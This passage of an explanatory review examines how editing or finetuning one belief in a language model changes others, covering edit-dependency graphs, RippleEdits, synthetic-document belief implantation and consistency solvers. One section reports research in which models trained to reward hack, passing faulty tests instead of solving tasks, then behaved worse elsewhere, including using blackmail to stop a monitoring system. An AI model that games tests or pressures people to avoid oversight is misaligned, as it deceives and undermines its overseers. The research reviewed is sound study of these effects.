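| Edges | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Density | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Mean number of incoming (and of outgoing) edges | 180 | 1,124 |
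| Incoming edges, 95th percentile | 1,088 | 5,347 |
| Outgoing edges, 95th percentile | 390 | 3,087 |
| Correct answers spoiled by an edit, 95th percentile | 211 | 2,752 |
| Update-transitivity | 66.64% | 24.38% (on 4,000 nodes) |

Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. For FEVER this is 1.88 million / (10,444 × 10,443) = 1.7%. Hase and colleagues used a different optimiser for each dataset, which may account for much of LeapOfThought's higher density, so we can't conclude that beliefs about its topics are more closely connected.

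They infer from the absence of isolated nodes that every belief can be changed by editing the right other belief. This doesn't quite follow, because a statement with only outgoing arrows isn't isolated, yet editing other beliefs doesn't change it. The absence is also unsurprising. Nodes average 180 arrows in and 180 out, and a graph with that many arrows placed at random would almost certainly have no isolated nodes.

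Hase and colleagues also infer from the high percentiles that some beliefs are "core" beliefs, which a model cannot change without changing hundreds of others. If the FEVER arrows were placed at random, about 5% of nodes would have more than 202 outgoing arrows. In the real graph, about 5% have more than 390, so some edits have unusually wide effects.

Incoming arrows are distributed much more unequally. The 522 FEVER statements with the most incoming arrows each have more than 1,088, so together they receive at least 30% of all arrows. The clearest pattern is therefore that some answers change after many different edits.

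A statement may also have many outgoing arrows because editing it damages the model. In slides about the work, Hase and colleagues describe 5% of the edits as highly damaging. On LeapOfThought, each of these turned more than 2,752 correct answers into wrong ones, almost a third of the statements in the graph. A person who changed a fundamental belief would revise many others, but would not start getting a third of all questions wrong.

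Whether an edit corrects an answer or makes it wrong may also affect how many other answers change. Correcting a wrong answer on LeapOfThought changed 4.5% of other answers on average. The graph's edits, most of which made a correct answer wrong, changed an average of 13.0%, which is the graph's density. This may be because the model was more confident in its correct answers, so the optimiser had to change the weights more to reverse them. If so, the number of outgoing arrows from a statement partly measures how hard the statement was to edit. A researcher could check this by comparing each statement's number of outgoing arrows with the model's original confidence in it.

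### Whether the edges make sense

Hase and colleagues drew a small part of the FEVER graph with nine statements, including "Middle-earth is a real place", "Bessie Smith died on April 26, 1937" and "Despicable Me 2 was written by Cinco Paul". Changing the model's answer about which album contains "Hot Right Now" also changed its answer about who wrote *Despicable Me 2*. They found no reason for such connections in the part they chose or in three others they picked at random. They conclude that whether one belief changes another appears "essentially random".

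That fairly describes what someone sees when reading the edges, but it may be too strong as a claim about the model. In a test set of thousands of claims about different films, singers and buildings, few pairs have any logical connection, so even an ideal reasoner's graph would be nearly empty. LeapOfThought contains 4,321 related pairs. If each had an arrow in both directions, those arrows would make up less than 0.1% of the graph's 9.71 million edges, and someone looking at random parts of the graph would almost never see one.

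Averages over many edits do show a pattern: wrong answers changed more often than right ones. On FEVER, a wrong answer changed after about 4% of edits to other statements and a right answer after 2.5%. These rates can't come from the graph in the table, because its density of 1.7% is lower than both. The difference is plausible, though, because wrong answers were less stable in other ways. For example, the models' answers to rewordings of a question agreed 69.5% of the time overall, but 91.8% of the time for questions they answered correctly and 61.4% for the rest.

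Edits also affected answers about the same subject more than other answers. Hase and colleagues tested this with a slightly larger model, BART-base, and facts about people and other subjects from the database Wikidata. For example, they edited the model's answer about which awards the chemist Mary Good received, then checked whether its answer about where she studied had changed, which the edit should not have affected. Edits made with an ordinary optimiser changed 59% of answers about the same subject, compared with 41% of other answers. The model's beliefs about the same subject were therefore more closely connected than its other beliefs, although the connection was not logical.

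When a model wrongly rejected the first statement of a LeapOfThought pair, it got the second right 58.3% of the time. After an ordinary optimiser corrected the first answer, this rose to 72.5%. Some of the arrows between paired statements probably reflect that one follows from the other, but nobody could tell this by looking at the whole graph.

### Transitivity compared with chance

Hase and colleagues expected a logically consistent model to have an update-transitivity of 100%. Suppose editing belief A flips the model's answer on B, and editing B flips its answer on C. Each belief has only two possible answers, so editing A gives B the same new answer as editing B directly. If C depends on B, editing A should flip C too.

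They make an exception for confounding beliefs. For example, let A be "The town has a power cut", B "The house's generator is running" and C "The house has two power supplies running at once". All three are false at first because the house is running on mains electricity. Someone who learned only that the generator was running would conclude that the house had two supplies running. But someone who learned that there was a power cut would infer that the generator was running and the mains supply was off, so B would flip and C would not. The confounding belief is that the mains supply is on, and a perfectly rational agent would break the chain from A to B to C here.

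Where they saw no reason to suspect a confounder, Hase and colleagues still expected that if one belief affects a second and the second affects a third, the first would also affect the third. In their illustration, the answer about "Hot Right Now" affects the answer about Bessie Smith's death, which affects the one about *Despicable Me 2*. As they expected, the answer about "Hot Right Now" also affects the one about *Despicable Me 2*. This chain counts as transitive even though none of its connections makes sense, so high transitivity is not evidence that the connections are reasonable.

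If the arrows were placed uniformly at random, the probability of an arrow from A to C would equal the graph's density, regardless of the other arrows. The score expected by chance is therefore 1.7% for FEVER and 13.0% for LeapOfThought. The measured score is 39 times the chance level for FEVER and almost twice the chance level for LeapOfThought.

This comparison doesn't account for the fragile answers. Suppose a tenth of the answers are fragile and each flips after a random 17% of edits, while the others never flip. The density is then 1.7%, as on FEVER. But the last statement in any chain must be fragile, because an edit has already flipped it, so the first edit also has a 17% chance of flipping it. Transitivity is therefore 17%, ten times the density, even though no belief has a special connection to any other.

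In general, if *d*ᵥ is the number of incoming arrows of statement *v* and *N* is the number of statements, a graph in which the statements differ only in how easily they flip has

expected transitivity ≈ Σ *d*ᵥ² / (*N* · Σ *d*ᵥ)

because *v* ends a chain in proportion to *d*ᵥ, and a random edit then flips it with probability *d*ᵥ / *N*. The full list of incoming arrows isn't in the paper, but the totals and percentiles limit the possible values. For LeapOfThought, the result is at least 23%, so the measured 24.38% is about what fragile answers alone would produce. For FEVER, it could be anywhere from 4% to 80%. The top of this range would require about 140 answers that flipped after every single edit, which seems unlikely, but the published statistics don't rule it out. To settle the question, a researcher could compare the real graph with randomised graphs that keep each node's number of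 edges.

### What an edge leaves out

An arrow shows that an answer changed, but not whether it changed in the right direction. Suppose a model correctly believes that vipers are vertebrates and wrongly denies that they have brains. An edit makes it reject the first statement, and it then accepts that vipers have brains. The graph gains an arrow between two statements that ought to be connected, even though the second answer changed in the wrong direction. Labelling each arrow with the old and new answers would show the direction without further experiments.

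The graph also leaves out changes in confidence that don't flip the answer, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, so it is a poor guide to how strongly two beliefs are connected. Counting only flips helps explain why some answers are fragile, since an answer with a probability near 0.5 will flip after almost any disturbance.

Some nodes are hardly beliefs. LeapOfThought includes "A sunlight is a good health" and labels "A detective desires equal opportunity" as true. It is hard to say what else a model should conclude after an edit to either one.

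We also don't know whether another copy of the model would produce the same edges. Hase and colleagues trained five copies on each dataset, differing only in their random starting points, but they report one graph per dataset. If another copy produced different edges, most of them would be accidents of training. A different editing method would also change the graph. On a set of factual questions, their specially trained editor left 80% of the other answers unchanged, and an ordinary optimiser left 75% unchanged.

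### A general leaning towards "True"

An edit may also make the model more inclined to answer "True", or "False", whatever the question. Many answers with probabilities near 0.5 would then flip together, and the graph would show arrows to all of them. This is an inference that Hase and colleagues did not test, but it fits several of their results.

When the researchers corrected the model's wrong answers on FEVER, its accuracy on other claims rose by 0.22 percentage points in the test data, where half of the claims are true, but fell by 0.18 points in another set, where 73% are true. They suggest that the different proportions may explain the rise. The model had also learned from data in which 73% of claims were true, so it presumably made most of its mistakes by accepting false claims. Correcting such a mistake pushes the model towards answering "False". If this makes it more likely to give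 that answer to every claim, its accuracy will rise where false claims are common and fall where they are rare.

Hase and colleagues say that the model seems too prone to answer "True" on LeapOfThought. The score was low (16.5%) on the reverse form of rules, which requires a model that gets the second statement of a pair wrong to reject the first. The models rejected only 6.3% of first statements and got 16.4% of second statements wrong, so the score could not have exceeded about 39% (6.3 / 16.4), even if every rejection had occurred in a pair where the second answer was wrong. The low score therefore reflects the models' reluctance to answer "False" as well as any missing link between the two beliefs.

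A researcher could check the existing graphs for this leaning by counting how many answers changed in the same direction as the edit. If edits from "True" to "False" mostly flipped other answers to "False", and the opposite edits mostly flipped them to "True", a general leaning would be the likely cause.

A control edit would be a better test. The researcher writes statements that have no bearing on anything else in the graph, such as "The village of Ombra has two wells", where the village is invented. They edit the model's answer to each one with the same optimiser, in the same direction and by about the same amount as the edit to *u*. Let Δ(*u*, *v*) be the change in the log-odds of *v* (the logit in Smolin and Wilder's formula) after the edit to *u*. Then

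adjusted effect of *u* on *v* = Δ(*u*, *v*) − average of Δ(*k*, *v*) over the control statements *k*

For example, suppose that confidence in *v* falls from 0.55 to 0.45 when the researcher edits *u*, and from 0.55 to 0.46 after a typical control edit. Hase and colleagues' method would draw an arrow from *u* to *v*, even though the control edit lowers confidence in *v* by almost as much.

The researcher should draw an arrow only if the effect of *u* is well outside the range of effects from the control edits. An error rate of 5% would be far too high, because with 109 million pairs of statements it would add more than 5 million false arrows to a graph that now has 1.88 million.

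Negations provide another check. If editing "A viper is a vertebrate" changes the answer to "A viper has a brain" because of what the statements mean, the answer to "A viper has no brain" should move in the opposite direction. A general leaning toward yes or no would move both answers the same way. This check requires a model that handles negation well, and small models may not.

### Later experiments on larger models

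As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a graph of factual beliefs built this way on a larger model. In their later work on editing, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on an artificial corpus instead. But several studies have used part of the same design, and their results support the suspicion that many arrows give little information about the edited belief.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected a model's mistakes one at a time and recorded which previously correct answers became wrong. They used 3,600 examples from 36 language tasks and three models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. In one case, correcting an answer about research methods in public relations changed the model's answer on whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were duplicates.

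Jin and Ren could explain how this arrow arose, though it looks as senseless as any in the FEVER graph. A model gives each possible next token a score and picks the token with the highest. The correction lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates", although neither word had any chance of being the answer to the question about research methods. A small part of this change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words had almost equal scores of −2.30 and −2.23. These fell to −2.56 and −2.63, which reversed their order.

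Jin and Ren also tried to predict which answers a correction would spoil. Their simplest method ignored the correction and chose the answers that other corrections had spoiled most often. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, ranged from 41 to 64 out of 100, depending on the model and the editing method. A trained predictor that also used the correction scored from 43 to 79. It did much better than the simple method on the smallest model, but only about two points better on the largest. Much of what anyone can currently predict about these arrows therefore comes from the fragility of the answers, though better predictors might still find more specific connections.

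The closest recent counterpart to a full belief graph describes traits instead of factual beliefs. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, cooperation and a tendency to claim sentience. They trained three models on 50 examples of each trait in turn and measured how much the other traits changed. One model had 120 billion parameters, almost a thousand times as many as RoBERTa-base.

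They also ran a control like the one described above, training each model on data that expressed no particular trait. The resulting changes correlated at 0.34 with the side effects of training on a specific trait. Drift, their term for the average effect on a trait of training the model on other traits, predicted those side effects better, with a correlation of 0.58, so a large part of the pattern doesn't depend on which trait the researchers chose to train. For one of the models, drift was mostly a return towards its behaviour before its developers trained it as an assistant.

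Drift did not explain all of the side effects, however. The side effects of training the same trait in the other two models predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.71. Some of this agreement may come from drift that the models share, or from the training examples, since text written to show one trait often shows others too. The effect of trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of B on A, with a correlation of 0.18, which is a good reason to draw these connections as arrows.

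*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a result that passes such a control. After training, models chose the belief behind the reactions about 19 to 22 percentage points more often on the test items. To check whether any training would have done this, the researchers used a neutral adapter, a set of added weights that they had not trained on any of the six beliefs in the study. Its effect averaged zero across the six beliefs, so training in general could not account for the shift. They also ruled out a general change in how positive or negative the replies were, the counterpart of a bias towards "True" or "False". A graph of factual beliefs would need the same controls before anyone could treat its arrows as connections between particular beliefs.

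## Editing experiments with a known right answer

Hase and colleagues recorded which answers changed after each edit, but they had no list of the answers that should have changed. In the experiments below, researchers list those answers before editing the model. They can then count two kinds of errors: missing edges, where an answer should have changed but did not, and spurious edges, where an answer changed but should not have.

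A study needs to count both missed and spurious edges. An edit that changes no other answers produces no spurious edges, even though it misses every true one, and an edit that scrambles the whole model misses few true edges because it changes most answers. The number of unrelated statements also matters. In an invented example, 10 of a model's 1,000 other answers should change after an edit. Six of them do, but so do 99 of the 990 that should not. The edit missed 40% of the true edges and wrongly changed only 10% of the unrelated answers, yet 99 of the 105 edges in the resulting graph are spurious.

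### One edit, six tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of such lists for thousands of edits. Its facts come from Wikidata, where each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Prince", "sibling" and "Tyka Nelson". In the paper's main example, the edit falsely adds Nicholas Carminowe as another sibling of the musician Prince. The benchmark then tests the edited model with six kinds of question.

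| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer | A failure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | A missing edge |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's | A missing edge |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded it | A missing edge |
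| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe | A missing edge |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before | A spurious edge |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before | A spurious edge |

The question about Prince's mother shows how hard it is to decide the right answers in advance. Siblings usually have the same mother, so someone who believed the edit would have reason to revise either Prince's mother or Carminowe's. Cohen and colleagues count a change to Prince's mother as an error. But one of their example logical rules derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would give Prince a new mother. The edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots raises the same problem.

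The benchmark's 4,000 edits fall into three subsets. One has 2,000 true facts that entered Wikidata recently. The other two have false facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Hand-written rules for 54 relations generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that an edit ought to change its severity, which amounts to the out-degree the edited belief should have. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it should also change which country the Colosseum is in and what language Romans speak, while giving Prince a brother should change few other facts.

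They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. For example, if an edit gave someone a new mother, they asked about that person's siblings only if the model could already name the new mother's children. A failure is then more likely to reflect a missing link between facts than a missing fact. The drawback is that the models were tested on different sets of questions. GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the five main models, kept 29% of the questions about recent facts, while GPT-3 kept 94% of those about popular subjects.

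Cohen and colleagues tested three ways to edit weights. MEND uses a second neural network to turn an ordinary training step into a more local one. ROME makes a small calculated change to the layers that seem to store a fact, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. On four models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, average scores over the six tests ranged from 38 to 66%. The models nearly always passed the alias test, which only asks for the edited belief using another name for its subject, but they did much worse on the other tests. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL passed 26.5% of the logical tests on average, and it kept only 37.6% of the facts about the same subject that should not have changed. About 62% of those facts changed, close to the 59% that Hase and colleagues measured with a different model and an ordinary optimiser.

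Beliefs with many connections were harder to revise coherently. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, passed 53.8% of the logical tests after ROME edits to random subjects but only 5.5% after edits to popular ones.

When a model fails a test, it has often still changed its answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave after ROME edits. Only 20.5% repeated the original answer. In 45% the model wrote something like "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong name or unrelated text. A graph that draws an arrow for every changed answer, as the all-pairs graph does, would therefore include about four-fifths of these failures as connections.

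### Why editing through the prompt did best

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. This method had the best scores overall. On random subjects, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3, which they could edit only through prompts, averaged between 78% and 90%, depending on the subset.

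On these tests, then, premise dependence came closer to the right connections than update dependence did.

Cohen and colleagues did not test why prompting worked better. One likely reason is that a prompt cannot damage stored facts. On popular subjects, when LLaMA got the edit as a prompt, it kept 78.0% of the facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 20.6% after a ROME edit. But less damage can't fully explain the improvement, because the score on the logical tests also rose, from 22.0% to 57.2%. With the new fact in the prompt, the model can presumably combine it with other facts while it answers. Failures were also milder, with 71% of LLaMA's failures under prompting being replies such as "unknown".

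The prompt's advantage depends on the model. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison, mostly on the popular subjects. With Vicuna-7B, a chat model, the prompt scored 82.0% and ROME 68.7%, but with GPT-J the prompt scored 26.1% and ROME 48.4%. Cohen and colleagues had left GPT-J out of their comparison because too few of its prompted edits could be tested. GPT-J is probably poorly suited to the method, since a model that only continues text may not treat "Imagine that" as an instruction.

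Zhao and colleagues then put five worked examples into the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the intermediate steps and the answer. On a different benchmark, whose questions require chains of two to four facts, Vicuna's score rose from 20.6% to 87.3%. The scoring was generous, because the model only had to answer one of three similar questions correctly. Still, such a large gain suggests that the model already had the facts it needed, and that many connections were missing because it hadn't worked through the steps. Current models often write out such steps without examples, so the early prompting scores probably underestimate how well they would do.

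### Closeness in the database and closeness in the model

RippleEdits looks for side effects within two steps of the edited fact in a knowledge graph, which is a database drawn as a network, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. That is a natural place to look if a model's connections follow the facts. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, doubted that they do. (They use "ripple effect" only for unwanted damage.)

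Their method, Graphical Impact Evaluation, compares the lists of numbers with which the model represents different facts. It picks the facts whose lists are most similar to that of the edited fact, then measures how much the edit changed the model's perplexity on them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ log P(token *i* | earlier tokens))

where *t* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens at each step. A rise after an edit means that the model has become less sure of the sentence.

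Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on about 30,000 facts from Wikidata. After one ROME edit, perplexity fell by 2.2 on the edited fact's direct neighbours in the knowledge graph and rose by 4.7 on facts with no path to it. In a graph that linked facts by similarity inside the model, perplexity instead rose by 1.1 on direct neighbours and fell by 1.0 on unconnected facts. Across editing methods, they found no consistent relation between a fact's distance from the edit in the knowledge graph and the damage to it. They say their method detects 90% of the overall effect with a tenth of the resources needed to check neighbours in the knowledge graph.

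Similarity does not reliably predict which facts an edit will affect either, at least once a model has taken many edits. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, perplexity rose by about 981 for direct neighbours in the similarity graph, 1,002 for facts two steps away and 995 for unconnected ones. By then the edits had damaged the model so badly that everything was affected.

They also built a small graph by editing 100 facts in sequence with MEMIT and linking each edited entity to the entities it affected most. As they added edits, this graph became more similar to the similarity graph and less similar to the knowledge graph. It is related to the all-pairs graph, but its nodes are people, places and things instead of statements.

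The study can't count missing edges, because it assumes that every fact except the edited one should stay the same. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a club in another country and the model rightly updates where he lives, the measure treats the update as damage. Exceeding the study's threshold for a significant change is also weak evidence of a connection. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at two standard deviations above the mean and found that the changes roughly followed a normal distribution. About 2% of values in any normal distribution are above that threshold, so some facts would count as significantly affected even if all the changes were noise.

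Despite these objections, one explanation for the senseless arrows in the FEVER graph remains plausible. Two statements may share an edge because the model represents them similarly, regardless of what they mean. A later section covers studies of gradients and representations that test this more directly.

### An artificial world with exact probabilities

RippleEdits has a right answer for each question, but no right probability. The artificial world that Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built supplies one.

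The corpus is based on ten Wikidata relations, paired so that one property makes another more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. A program wrote sentences about each subject. It drew the second property of each pair at random, with probabilities that depended on the first, and repeated the draw several times, so the sentences sometimes disagreed. It also wrote sentences with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". The corpus has 204 million tokens and contains 100,000 basic facts.

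A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences plays the ideal reasoner. It starts with every school equally likely and counts each sentence as one observation:

P(school) = (1 + sentences naming that school) / (number of schools + all sentences about the person's school)

It finds the probability of an occupation by averaging over the schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

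Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two schools and that eight sentences place a woman at the first. If each school starts with a count of one, P(first school) = 9/10 = 0.9. If 70% of the first school's graduates and 20% of the second's are film producers, the probability that she is one is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. An edit then moves her to the second school, and the researcher has to decide how many observations the edit counts as. If it counts as 170, P(second school) rises to 171/180 = 0.95, and the probability that she is a producer should fall to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.225. In their 5,000 test cases, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues gave an edit either a weight of 1,000 observations or the smallest weight that made the new fact at least 95% likely.

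They trained an 83-million-parameter language model from scratch on the corpus until it had memorised over 90% of the facts. They made each edit by training a small addition to some of the model's weights. The next table covers the edits that would change the ideal reasoner's answer to the dependent question. "Error" is the average distance between the model's probability and the exact one.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
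|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact (her school) | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact (her occupation) | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another subject, same relation | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another subject, dependent relation | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The model made almost no spurious changes to other subjects, but it also missed nearly every change it should have made. For example, one edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change.

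Logical connections were missing too. The edited model gave a high probability to the sentence about Coates's new university, but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". Over all the edits, the violation score for "true" and "false" sentences rose from 0.40 to 0.52. The scores for "and", "or" and "not" hardly changed, but they were already poor before the edits, apparently because the model had never learned what these words mean.

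There are two possible explanations for the 1%. Either the model had learned that occupation depends on school and the edit failed to use that link, or it had memorised each person's school and occupation separately and had no link to use. In the second case it resembles Abe from the steel-subsidy example, who holds two beliefs side by side, while the Bayesian model resembles Bob. A researcher could tell which is true by giving the model a new person's school and asking for their occupation. The ideal reasoner gives no separate weight to the sentences that called Coates a producer. That is right if occupation depends only on school, but in ordinary life someone who had read several times that she was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it.

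The test shows that an edit can install a belief perfectly without connecting it to the model's other beliefs. The result is weaker evidence about current chat models, which are far larger, are trained on ordinary prose and can reason before they answer.

### Beliefs implanted with thousands of documents

The edits described so far each targeted one short fact. Since 2025, researchers have also used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of machine-written articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if a false claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with older ones on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters.

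They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible news, some were technical errors, and a few, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were absurd. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts and kept the best one. They also split the description into single sentences and implanted those with AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly.

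One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of question to see how far it reached:

- Practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
- Questions about consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- Rough estimates several steps away, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

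A second language model judged whether each reply fitted the false world or the real one. Both the documents and the prompts changed the answers to all three kinds of question, though the most absurd facts often didn't change the answers in the practical tasks. The belief about gravity even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often installing one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, so the weakness of direct edits in RippleEdits was not limited to small, old models.

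When Slocum and colleagues told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, or had another model argue with them, the prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it, except, again, when the fact was absurd. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text. Its answer to the belief question, and therefore any edge from that belief, depended on how the researchers asked.

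These results don't show that the change spread from one belief to the others through the model's own connections. The description behind the documents includes supporting background and possible implications of the false fact, so the training may have taught some of the tested consequences directly. If so, the researchers changed several nodes at once, and the answers are weak evidence about the edges between them. Slocum and colleagues had a good reason to include the implications, which specify what else is true in the false world, such as whether the new law of gravity changes the length of a year on Earth. But to measure an edge, researchers have to keep the consequence out of the training text.

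*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes close to meeting this condition. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts. Before each document, the prompt gave the relevant fact in a marked place. They then put a new false fact in that place and asked the model about its consequences. The training documents did not cover the new fact, so they could not have spelled out its consequences.

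In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the model has to estimate how high Canada's capital is above sea level. They counted a reply as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model did nearly as well on questions about consequences and on rough estimates as models trained on documents about the fact being tested. It did less well on invented events set after its training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. It also backed down more easily when a user insisted that it was wrong.

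So a model can draw many of the consequences by itself. These connections are examples of premise dependence. Training on many facts taught the model to treat a premise as something it knows.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that the ordinary method creates a spurious connection. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including places and substances they had invented, such as the Ondari River and "orrenite". Training on documents about one unrelated false fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability. The effect resembles a general leaning towards "True" and would add the same kind of false arrows to a belief graph. Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem when they left out the web pages and the marker at the start of each document. Their models then brought up the implanted fact in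 reply to unrelated questions.

### Narrow training and distant answers

Even ordinary training on a new fact can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) uses the term "priming" for a model's tendency to apply a newly learned fact in contexts where it doesn't belong. In tests with 1,320 varied texts, the strength of priming could be predicted from the probability that the model gave to a text's key words before learning the text. Two methods reduced priming by 50 to 95% while the model still learned the new information. One rewrites the text so that it leads up to the new fact in smaller steps, and the other discards part of the weight update.

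A spurious arrow can thus depend on how surprising its starting belief was, regardless of the belief it points to. This supports the earlier suspicion that the number of arrows leaving a statement partly measures how hard that statement was to edit. If teaching the same fact in a different way removes most of the side effects, the original teaching method caused many of the arrows.

Political training seems to produce a more orderly pattern. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then asked them about politics and their broader worldview, and gave them a task that measures gender bias. The models' answers shifted less as the questions moved further in meaning from the training conversations, but the training still affected their results on the gender bias task. In a belief graph, the arrows from the political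 opinions would be strong to nearby opinions and weaker to distant ones.

But the conversations may have taught the models a persona, which would be a confounder, as with the schoolteacher and the medieval scholar. People's political opinions come in bundles, so a model that has learned to sound like a conservative will change its answers to many questions at once. Naming the same persona in every prompt, before and after the training, would help separate the two explanations. If the answers to distant questions still shift, a change of default persona can't fully explain the shift.

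Narrow training can make a model harmful or deceptive in unrelated conversations. This can happen to models that learn to write insecure code without saying so, and to models that learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent the connection between reward hacking and this wider misbehavior by implanting a belief in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied the belief in related contexts and defended it in debate, so it passed the kinds of test that Slocum and colleagues had designed.

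Next, Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing them, which taught it to cheat. They then scored its behaviour from 0 to 1 in simulated situations, such as one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat without first reading the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs, and those that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The implanted belief therefore appears to have worsened the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour. A sentence in the training prompt that called the cheating acceptable did prevent that spread.

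In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models trained on them adopted those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but are poor at overriding an old one. A model may therefore agree in every test that reward hacking is acceptable, yet still connect cheating with other bad behaviour, which the belief was supposed to prevent.

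## Asking the model for its beliefs and the rules between them

A researcher can also draw a belief graph by asking the model for the edges. The researcher first asks whether a viper is a vertebrate and whether it has a brain, then asks whether being a vertebrate implies having a brain. If the model agrees, the researcher adds an arrow for this stated rule. This method takes a few questions per edge instead of a round of training, and it works on models whose weights are secret. But a model may endorse a rule that doesn't affect its answers to other questions.

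The first systems of this kind asked the model only for its beliefs and took the rules from elsewhere.

### Rules from people, from a classifier and from the model

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They gathered 2,612 rules by hand from existing databases, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". They then ran a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the lowest total penalty for overriding the model's answers and breaking rules.

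Macaw's beliefs included, for example, that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate, a combination that one of the rules forbids. The solver rejected "A pine is a vertebrate" because rejecting "A pine is a plant" would have broken several other rules, including one about trees.

Most of Macaw's mistakes came from a bias towards answering "True", which also affected the editing experiments. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones included "A poodle is a bathroom". The solver raised the F1 score from 69 to 86 and consistency to about 95%. Part of the F1 gain came from how the answer key was made. Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the rest from the same rules that the solver enforced.

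Many weak rules together could also override a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that gets its rules from a classifier instead of a prepared list. The classifier is a second model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of a larger version of Macaw from 85.5 to 93.1 and its consistency from 87.1% to 94.7%. Mitchell and colleagues measured consistency against the hand-gathered rules, while the solver had used the classifier's, so this improvement is better evidence than one measured on the solver's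 own rules. If ConCoRD's output is read as a belief graph, the nodes come from Macaw and the edges from the classifier, so any other model that gave the same answers would have the same edges.

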